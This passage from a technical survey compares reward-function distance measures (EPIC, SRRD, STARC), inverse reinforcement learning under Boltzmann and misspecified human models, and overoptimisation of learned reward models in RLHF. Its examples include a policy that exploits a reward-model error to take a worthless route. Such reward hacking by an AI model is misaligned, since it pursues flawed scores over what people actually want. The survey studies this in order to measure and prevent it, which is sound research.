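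In practice one may know the rewards only for a sample of transitions. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the potentials then no longer cancel in EPIC, because the usual estimate of its averages divides by the number of transitions in a complete sample and so counts every missing one as zero. In an example with eight states, they changed the potentials at random 1,000 times and recalculated the canonical reward of one transition each time. With a complete sample it stayed constant, as it should. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

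Their alternative, SRRD, mostly averages over transitions of the kind found in the sample:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s. S₃ contains all starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. Three averages resemble those in EPIC and DARD but leave some potentials uncancelled, and the four terms with S₅ and S₆ cancel them.

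Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the leftover shaping, relative to the possible size of the canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all transitions from states to their own successors. Because these are upper limits, they do not show that SRRD has the smallest error in every case.

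Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, based on the closest examples with known agents. They tested 28 combinations of task and type of reward, including robot manipulation, StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. For one method of inferring rewards in a simulated drone battle, accuracy rose from 65.1% with DARD to 78.3% with SRRD, but in several other cases the gain was only a percentage point or two. Recognising an agent is also a different task from predicting regret. SRRD removes shaping but not redistribution, so it gives the same misleading distance of 0.10 for the ferry and the bridge.

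Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these tests because its usual canonical form requires the value of a policy in every state. Calculating those values can take almost as much computation as training a policy, and comparing reward functions directly is supposed to avoid that computation.

### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all compare two known reward functions, but a person's true reward function is normally unknown. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead compare a reward function with a person's ranking of some trajectories. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way and Q the number that they rank in opposite ways. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the reward function and Y the number tied only for the person. The Trajectory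 Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It also works for gambles between trajectories. In one example, a reward function gives 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward function prefers it to staying parked. Most people would not. If a person agrees with the other five comparisons, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

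Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping cannot change the coefficient if the two options in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. This condition is necessary because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each option's return, which could favour one option if their starting states were distributed differently.

Like accuracy, the coefficient counts disagreements without weighing them, so it cannot tell the two pairs of travellers apart and gives 0.33 for both.

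The coefficient can still help people choose between reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid. The participants chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The coefficient was based on a ranking of 12 trajectories by the task's performance score, which stood in for an expert. A real expert's ranking might contain errors and would take time to produce.

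*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient as its main measure, with 500 trajectories per task and a known true reward function in place of a person. In a task about insulin for diabetes patients, a language model given a very detailed description of one true reward function wrote reward functions with an average coefficient of only 0.21. The average was 0.84 when a language model used the same description to answer preference queries and the method learned weights from those answers. For one reward function in a traffic task, writing the function directly did slightly better, at 1.00 against 0.97. The 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward function and include both good and bad behaviour. However, a reward function with an error like Mirage's could still score well if none of those policies came near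 the state where the error occurs.

### Fitting the distance to the use

A distance that suits one purpose can thus be too strict or too lenient for another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes, much as Ramachandran and Amir do, between understanding a person, which requires knowing their real preferences, and imitating them, which does not.

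Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method that describes a problem by the available feedback and the intended application, and gives each application its own loss. The loss is regret in the new environment if the application is planning there, and the error in the predicted difference if it is predicting how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another. A distance between reward functions is the right loss only if the reward function itself is the goal, for instance because nobody has yet decided how to use it. Their method outputs the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all reward functions that fit the feedback.

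Suppose a traveller with linear preferences took Middle, which implies that w lies between 0.375 and 0.667. If the task is to repeat the journey, the machine takes Middle and its worst-case loss is zero. If Middle is closed, Safe could be worse than Fast by up to 2.33, and Fast could be worse than Safe by up to 1.75. Choosing Safe with probability 3/7 and Fast otherwise limits the expected loss to 1 for any w in this range. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application, so the same observation has an uninformativeness of 0 for the first task and 1 for the second.

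If the task is instead to report w with the smallest possible worst error, the answer is the midpoint, 0.521. With Middle closed, a machine planning with this estimate would always take Fast, because Fast has a cost of 4.87 and Safe has a cost of 5.17. The traveller could then lose up to 1.75 instead of 1. No single estimate of the weights, including this one, is the best basis for this decision, because the safest choice is a random mixture, which a planner would never select for any w at which one route is strictly better.

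Lazzati and Metelli's approach guards against the worst case and so ignores how likely each w is. A machine with a probability distribution over w could choose the route with the lowest expected loss, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed. Lazzati and Metelli's approach also requires someone to name the application in advance. When that is impossible, a strict distance such as STARC is a reasonable precaution, because it limits the loss for every pair of policies in the environment it is computed for.

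## When behaviour is partly random: smooth responses and the way back from behaviour to reward

So far, behaviour has mostly meant the single best route, which stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly. A person who follows the Boltzmann model instead takes every route with some probability, and these probabilities change smoothly, though sometimes steeply, with the weights. An observer can learn more about the weights from these probabilities than from the best route alone, which raises the question of how accurately the observer could infer the reward function from behaviour.

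### From a jump to a steep curve

The table shows how often three travellers take each route when the rationality parameter β is 1 or 10.

| β | Weight on time | Safe | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 49.3% | 43.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 5.5% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 23.1% | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 73.1% | 26.9% |

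With β = 1, changing w from 0.36 to 0.39 moves 7% of journeys to a different route, and changing it from 0.39 to 0.65 moves 37%, so the larger weight distance gives the larger change in behaviour. With β = 10 the figures are 54% and 27%, which reverses the order. With β = 100 they are over 99.99% and under 0.01%, almost the same as for travellers who always take the best route. At least on this map, weight distance predicts changes in behaviour better for erratic travellers than for consistent ones.

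A small change δ in the weights changes the probability of a trajectory τ by approximately

β P(τ) (φ(τ) − φ̄) · δ,

where φ̄ is the average of the features over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. Behaviour responds most when the person is torn between trajectories with very different features, and there the response grows in proportion to β. Near w = 0.375, the probability of Safe falls from 90% to 10% as w rises by 0.055 if β = 10, and by 0.0055 if β = 100. Far from a boundary, a higher β makes behaviour less sensitive. At w = 0.5, Safe and Fast each account for 21% of journeys if β = 1 but for only one journey in 22,000 if β = 10.

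The kinks in the optimal value also become smooth. A Boltzmann traveller acts as if maximising the average reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. The highest attainable value of this sum is

V(w) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β w · φ(τ)).

Its slope is φ̄ and its curvature is β times the covariance of the features. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the same curvature in multi-step problems to measure how strongly behaviour responds to each possible change in the reward. They prove that a small error in the reward parameters causes regret at most proportional to the squared error, measured with this curvature.

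For the traveller with w = 0.36 and β = 1, the curvature is about 22, so an estimate of 0.39 causes a regret, including the entropy term, of about ½ × 22 × 0.03² = 0.010. The regret rises to 0.064 for β = 10 and to 0.12 for a traveller who never errs. Villin and colleagues' constants grow with β, and their theory does not cover people who never err.

### Measuring a step in the weights by the change in policy

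In a task with many steps, one can apply the Boltzmann formula to each action:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, use this policy to learn from an expert. They search for the reward parameters θ whose policy comes closest to the expert's, adding up squared differences in action probabilities and giving more weight to states that the expert visits often. The difficulty, as they put it, is that the map from parameters to policies is "both nonsmooth and highly redundant".

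The Boltzmann formula removes the jumps. Some kinks remain, because Q* assumes the best choice at every later step and that choice can switch. But Neu and Szepesvári prove that Q* is Lipschitz, which means that its rate of change has a limit. Suppose that changing θ by a distance of 1 changes the reward at any single step by at most R. One can compute Q* by starting from zero and repeatedly updating every value from the values one step later. If the values after some number of updates change with θ at a rate of at most L, the next update gives a rate of at most R + γL. The rate for Q* is therefore at most

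R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a small change in the parameters θ can change an action's value up to 100 times as much as it changes the reward at one step. A Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, so one can search for θ using gradients. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of Q* with respect to a weight is the discounted total of that feature from taking action a and then following the optimal policy.

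To deal with the redundancy, Neu and Szepesvári measure a step in the parameters by how much it changes the policy. Let h(θ) be the policy and h′ the matrix of its derivatives. A small step Δ changes the policy by a squared distance of about

Δᵀ G Δ, with G = h′ᵀh′.

For a traveller with β = 10, a step of 0.01 in w changes the list of route probabilities by about 0.2 if w starts at 0.36, but by only 0.00005 if w starts at 0.5. If every route charged the same toll, the weight on the toll would not affect any choice, so changing it would have length zero.

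Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given change in the parameters, while natural gradient descent takes the one that reduces it fastest for a given change in the policy. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the pseudoinverse of G, a form of inverse that leaves out directions of length zero. With small enough steps, the policies the search passes through do not depend on the units of the features or on how the designer has combined them.

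Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10-by-10 grids, where each move succeeded 70% of the time and the reward was a weighted sum of five random features. The learner usually had ten expert trajectories of 100 steps each. The table gives the average error in the learned policy for the natural gradient, the plain gradient, RPROP (a plain gradient method that adapts its step sizes) and Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm.

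| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The transformed features were random mixtures of the original ones and could still express the true reward, but the perturbed features generally could not, because they contained random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum. The plain gradient did best with the original features but was far worse than the natural gradient with the transformed and perturbed ones. In theory, mixing the features should not affect the natural gradient, so its improvement from 0.0051 to 0 probably comes from the finite steps or the random draws. Results for the perturbed features varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the plain gradient and 0.30 for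 maximum margin.

Neu and Szepesvári designed their method after noticing that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the expert collects features of (0, 1) and the learner collects (−0.01, 1). With equal weights, the learner earns 99% of the expert's reward. But if the first feature should have counted 1,000 times as much, the expert still earns 1 unit and the learner earns 1 − 1,000 × 0.01 = −9. Abbeel and Ng's theorem remains true because it assumes a weight vector of length at most 1 in the learner's units, but that assumption matters a great deal when a designer has chosen the units arbitrarily.

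### Placing rewards by the choices they explain

The metric G compares reward parameters that are very close together. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) needed a comparison that also works for distant ones. They search for reward functions under which the expert's demonstrations are likely. Testing each one requires solving a planning problem, so they predict the likelihood at untried parameters from nearby ones already tried. These predictions are poor if nearness is measured by Euclidean distance, because distant parameters can produce the same behaviour.

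Their ρ-projection replaces the parameters with a list of numbers, one for each demonstration. For a demonstration τ, one samples random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length and calculates

ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / [exp(R_θ(τ)) + Σ exp(R_θ(τ′))].

This is the Boltzmann probability of choosing the demonstration from the sample, with β = 1. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping map to almost the same point if the trajectories are long, because all the trajectories start in the same state.

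If the only demonstration is Middle and the sample contains Safe and Fast, the travellers with w = 0.36, 0.39 and 0.65 have ρ = 0.44, 0.48 and 0.50. The last two are now the closest pair, although their weights differ much more than those of the first two. Adding a demonstration of Safe gives the three travellers second coordinates of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.05, and the last two are again far apart. The distance depends heavily on which trajectories the expert demonstrated. Unlike STARC, it also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 lowers the first traveller's ρ for Middle from 0.44 to 0.23, although the routes keep the same order.

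On a small grid, Balakrishnan and colleagues' search matched the expert's reward after an average of 16 trials with the ρ-projection and 30 with Euclidean distance, though both numbers varied greatly between runs. On a model of the Borlänge road network, the averages were 2 with the ρ-projection and 9.5 with Euclidean distance. In a maze with continuous movement, 80% of searches succeeded with the ρ-projection and 20% with Euclidean distance.

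In the road network, quite different reward functions also explained the drivers' routes equally well, as long as they had the right trade-off between travel time and left turns. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target. Later in the search, the method found reward functions that made the demonstrations more likely, but they rewarded the arm for being anywhere within a large sphere around the target, and the success rate fell.

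### Working back from choice probabilities

If a person follows the Boltzmann model in a single choice, one can recover the differences in reward exactly:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β (R(A) − R(B)).

A traveller with β = 1 who takes Safe 49.3% and Middle 43.7% of the time must value Safe 0.12 more than Middle, which implies w = 0.36. From the traveller's best route alone, we could infer only that w is below 0.375. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this ambiguity disappears in problems with many steps if, in every state, some known policy has an expected reward of zero.

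Mistakes can therefore help an observer who knows how the person makes them. For the traveller above, an error of one percentage point in the observed share of Safe changes the inferred w by only about 0.005. For a traveller with w = 0.5 and β = 10, an observer would have to watch tens of thousands of journeys to see Safe chosen even a few times. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that human errors can be more informative than perfect behaviour even when the errors do not follow the Boltzmann model.

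Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether similar policies must come from similar reward functions. They measure the distance between reward functions with a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. They call a model of the person separating if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. They prove that a model is separating if and only if an error of up to δ in the policy, whether from limited data or from a wrong model, cannot cause an error above ε in the reward. The proof assumes that the learner's model can still produce the erroneous policy.

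If the reward functions under consideration include all those of some fixed length, no continuous model passes this test for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. This theorem covers the Boltzmann model, which is continuous. For example, multiplying the rewards for w = 0.36 by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders and are at a distance of 1. With β = 1, however, travellers with either set of rewards take each route about a third of the time, and their route probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

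Requiring all reward functions to have the same length does not rule out such cases, because adding a large constant to every reward makes the length come almost entirely from a part that does not affect behaviour. A similar problem arises when people choose very consistently. With β = 100, the travellers with 0.39 and 0.65 choose differently on fewer than one journey in 10,000, but their reward functions are 0.84 apart.

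One can avoid both problems by setting a lower and an upper limit on the length of the part of the reward that affects behaviour. With finitely many states and actions, these parts form a closed and bounded set. The Boltzmann policy depends continuously on them, and different parts give different policies. Reward functions at least ε apart therefore produce policies that differ by at least some positive amount, which may be very small.

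### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong assumption exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann agent whose reward function is within ε of the person's own. Villin and colleagues prove that, in a similar case, the learned reward transfers about as well as it would with a correct model, except for an extra regret proportional to the person's own regret.

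A wrong value of β meets Skalse and Abate's condition, because β and the size of the rewards appear only as a product. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their earlier paper, established this. If the learner assumes β = 2 for a traveller with β = 1, it infers rewards half as large and still ranks the routes correctly. In Villin and colleagues' setting, the error does hurt the machine's performance, because the machine also acts partly at random and the size of the rewards determines how random it is.

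Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions, which is typical of unrelated reward functions. The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping. Suppose a reward function gives a traveller 900 for arriving at an inn and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 the two cancel, so a learner that assumes this value cannot tell whether the reward function includes them. If the traveller's real discount factor is 0.91, the visit is worth 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which could outweigh all other rewards.

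The proof for transition probabilities uses redistribution. For example, a reward of 200 when a ferry is on time and −800 when it is late averages zero if 80% of ferries are on time, but −10 if 79% are. These examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition considers the worst case and that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of these results.

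### A bound that shrinks with the error in the model

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. For any continuous-action task, assumed model and finite set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person arbitrarily close to the model. Each demonstrated action is the person's most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction makes actions more likely only in tiny intervals around the demonstrated ones. These intervals have very little total probability, so real demonstrations would rarely all fall inside them.

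Their positive result concerns the average over such data sets. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ′ the ones that make the demonstrations most likely under the assumed model. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states that the person visits. This is the average log-likelihood that one loses by predicting the person's actions with the model, given the true parameters, instead of with their actual policy. Then

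E‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) K.

The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of parameters fits the demonstrations best under the person's true policy.

With unlimited data, we can prove the bound using log-concavity of the assumed model alone. Among the model's parameters, θ′ predicts the person's actions best, so by log-concavity θ predicts them worse than θ′ by at least (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². No prediction can do better than the person's actual policy, and θ does worse than that policy by K, so θ does worse than θ′ by at most K. Hence (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² is at most K.

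For the three routes with β = 1, c is about 3.05. Suppose that, out of habit, a traveller with w = 0.36 takes Middle two percentage points more often, and Safe two points less often, than the Boltzmann model predicts. Then K = 0.00086, and by the bound the error in w is at most 0.024. The actual error is smaller, since the learner infers w = 0.367. If the habit shifted five points instead of two, the estimate would rise to 0.378, and a machine that always takes the best route for its estimate would take Middle instead of Safe. With β = 10, a traveller with w near 0 almost never leaves Safe, so c drops to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound becomes useless.

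Some ordinary tasks violate log-concavity. In Hong and colleagues' nine-cell grid example, going up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who often sees the person go up cannot tell whether the parameter is low or high.

They prove that K is at most proportional to the error when the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, but the constants are large. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit on K is 8.9. A limit that high allows a model as bad as one that gives a person's actual choices a probability of one in 7,000.

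Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the size of these constants. On three small grids, they simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In all these cases, small differences between the model and the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. They then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. Skalse and Abate mention that Chan and colleagues also found smaller errors with better models. But Hong and colleagues inferred only one number in each experiment, the value of the goal or the position of the landing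 pad, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The two analyses allow different reward functions, which is why they seem to contradict each other on the discount factor. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which implies that parameters far apart always give clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that such separation fails when the set of reward functions is broad enough. In the inn example with γ = 0.9, behaviour stays the same when the reward for arriving and the penalty for leaving are changed together. The probabilities have no curvature in that direction, so c is zero. The problem may disappear if the designer's features cannot express such combinations but can still express what the person wants.

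Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between parameters, so a small error does not guarantee a good policy when the rewards themselves are small. Skalse and Abate's distance avoids this weakness but, like any STARC distance, can be large even when two rewards have the same best policy.

The choice among reward functions that fit equally well also matters. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes an earlier bound on the set of reward functions that explain a behaviour and extends it to several agents. Under this bound, each reward function that fits the true behaviour and transition probabilities is close to one that fits the estimated behaviour and transition probabilities. The maximum distance between the two grows with the error in the transition probabilities and with the size of the values involved. A small error therefore moves the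 set only slightly if the values are moderate, but the learner can still pick a member of the set that is far from the true reward function, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not correct the choice.

A good fit does not show that the model of the person is right. Under the maximum-entropy model, a version of the Boltzmann model for many steps, some reward function explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward need not be the person's own if the person does not decide as the model assumes. If the reward function is more restricted, an error in the model may show up as a mismatch in behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers who notice only part of the road, and fits their behaviour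 with a method that assumes they notice everything. The drivers cross two patches of ice about equally often. The policy from the best-fitting reward function crosses only the first, largely avoids the second and sometimes fails to reach the goal.

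## Learned reward models: small error on the data, large loss after optimisation

A weighted sum of a few features is often too simple to describe what people want. Developers of language models therefore train a reward model, a neural network that scores a whole response to a prompt. They usually train it by fitting the Boltzmann model to people's comparisons. The network's individual parameters cannot be meaningfully compared with a person's weights, so developers measure how wrong its scores are on a sample of responses. They then train a policy to maximise those scores, and the policy may produce responses that are rare in the sample.

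### An error on one journey in a hundred

Suppose a reward model is trained to score three routes from records of past journeys. It scores two correctly but gives the top score to the third, which is worthless because it crosses a frozen lake where the ice is thin.

| Route | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old road | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New road | 19% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
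| Ice track | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is only 0.01. If we draw two journeys from the data that took different routes, the reward model scores the better one higher 94% of the time. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward takes the ice track on every journey and earns 0 instead of 0.9.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, limit how far a policy's learned reward can be from its true reward. The difference is at most

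C · √(mean squared error on the data),

where C, the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy has moved away from the data. To calculate it, one divides the policy's probability of each option by the option's share of the data, squares these ratios, averages them over the data and takes the square root. The ice policy takes the track 100 times as often as the data do, so C = √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The root of the mean squared error is 0.1, and the product is 1, which is exactly the difference between the learned and the true reward. For a policy that copied the data, C would be 1 and the difference could not exceed 0.1.

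### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret if the data include every state and action with some probability. But they also prove that, for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

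A choice between routes shows why both are true. Let ε be the average absolute error and p the smallest share of the data that any route has. The machine chooses a worse route only if the learned reward is too high for that route or too low for the best one, and its regret is at most the sum of these two errors. Each of the two routes makes up at least p of the data, so the sum is at most ε/p. In the example, this limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, close to the actual regret of 0.9. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.05, the average error would have to be 0.0005 or less.

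The guarantee becomes useless when there are many options. If more than 1/ε of them are bad, at least one bad option must make up less than ε of the data. A reward model that gives this option the top score and is right about everything else has an average error below ε. A language model can produce far more than a million bad responses to a prompt, so even a reward model with an average error of one in a million could give a bad response the top score. This shows only that such a reward model exists, and training may not produce it.

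One remedy is to distrust scores that rest on little data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the usual estimate of the reward parameters can converge to the truth, in a measure weighted by the data, while the policy that maximises the estimated reward still fails. A pessimistic policy does nearly as well as possible if the data cover good behaviour. Such a policy maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data, as *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains. If the data put the new road between 0.88 and 0.92 and the ice track anywhere between 0 and 1, the pessimistic choice is the new road. But if the new road were the one with little data, a pessimistic machine would stay on the old road and lose 0.4.

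### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually rely on a different precaution. They start from a reference policy and subtract from the learned reward a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference. The best policy under this combined objective gives each option a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(learned reward / λ).

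If the reference policy chooses routes as often as they appear in the data, the penalty has the following effect.

| λ | Journeys over the ice | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 28% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 89% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then falls sharply. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A moderate penalty helps a great deal here, but choosing its value requires knowing the true rewards. Fluri and colleagues prove that a learned reward with low error can still lead to high regret under penalties of this kind.

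The penalty does keep the learned policy from abandoning good options altogether. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares the learned policy with the ideal policy, which is trained with the same penalty on the true reward. It bounds how many times more often the ideal policy can choose an option, and this bound grows exponentially with the reward error divided by λ. In the example, the ideal policy takes the new road 1.13 times as often as the learned one when λ is 0.1, and 8.8 times as often when λ is 0.02. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty and enough coverage, acting directly on the estimates can need the same order of samples as pessimism. This is consistent with the earlier failure result, which concerns policies that maximise the estimated reward without a penalty.

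All of this assumes that the learned reward has an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by a million, and the reference policy produces that response once in 10¹² attempts. A policy that produces it once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average learned reward by 1,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. With still larger and rarer errors, the learned reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero and the true reward does not change. Bounded or light-tailed rewards prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also notes that training may not find such a policy, and that the true reward may improve as the learned reward grows.

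### New policies trained on a fixed reward model

In many experiments the policy and the reward model are trained together. The policy acts, people or a simulation compare stretches of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated rewards. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the next comparisons can correct that error. Good performance by this policy therefore does not show that the final reward model would be safe to use for training a new policy from scratch.

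McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the reward model and training a new policy from a random start. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

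A possible reason is that with 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons concerned behaviour that already earned a high reward, while with 1 million they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A new policy starts out behaving badly, and the 8-million-step reward model had little data on bad behaviour to learn from. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they found no significant effect of this sort in small grids.

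One of those grids has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was arbitrary and sometimes higher than anywhere else. Across 20 runs with a single network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging works here because the five networks seldom assign a mistakenly high reward to the same place, but it would not remove an error that all five learned from the data.

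### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

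After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 from the reference had a negative average score under the stand-in for people. After four rounds, policies at the same divergence scored above zero. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best, as did restarting the policy from the reference each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

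Wolf and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned reward model and the stand-in. Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, so they compared whole distributions of scores. They first shifted and scaled each reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

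Here x and x′ are scores from one reward model, y and y′ are scores from the other, and k is a similarity measure that decreases as two scores move apart. The discrepancy fell from round to round, but within every round it rose again once the policy had moved far from the reference.

A low value of this distance is weak evidence of agreement, because it does not depend on which response received which score. Suppose one reward model gives half of the responses +1 and the other half −1, and a second model gives the opposite scores. The two distributions are identical, so the distance is zero, although the models disagree about every comparison between the halves. EPIC and STARC would put these two models as far apart as possible. A high value can also mislead, because adding a different constant for each prompt changes the distribution of scores without changing which response is best.

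### Accuracy as a predictor of the trained policy

Most developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward function, with the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained a policy on the copy and measured its improvement as a share of the improvement available from training on the true rewards.

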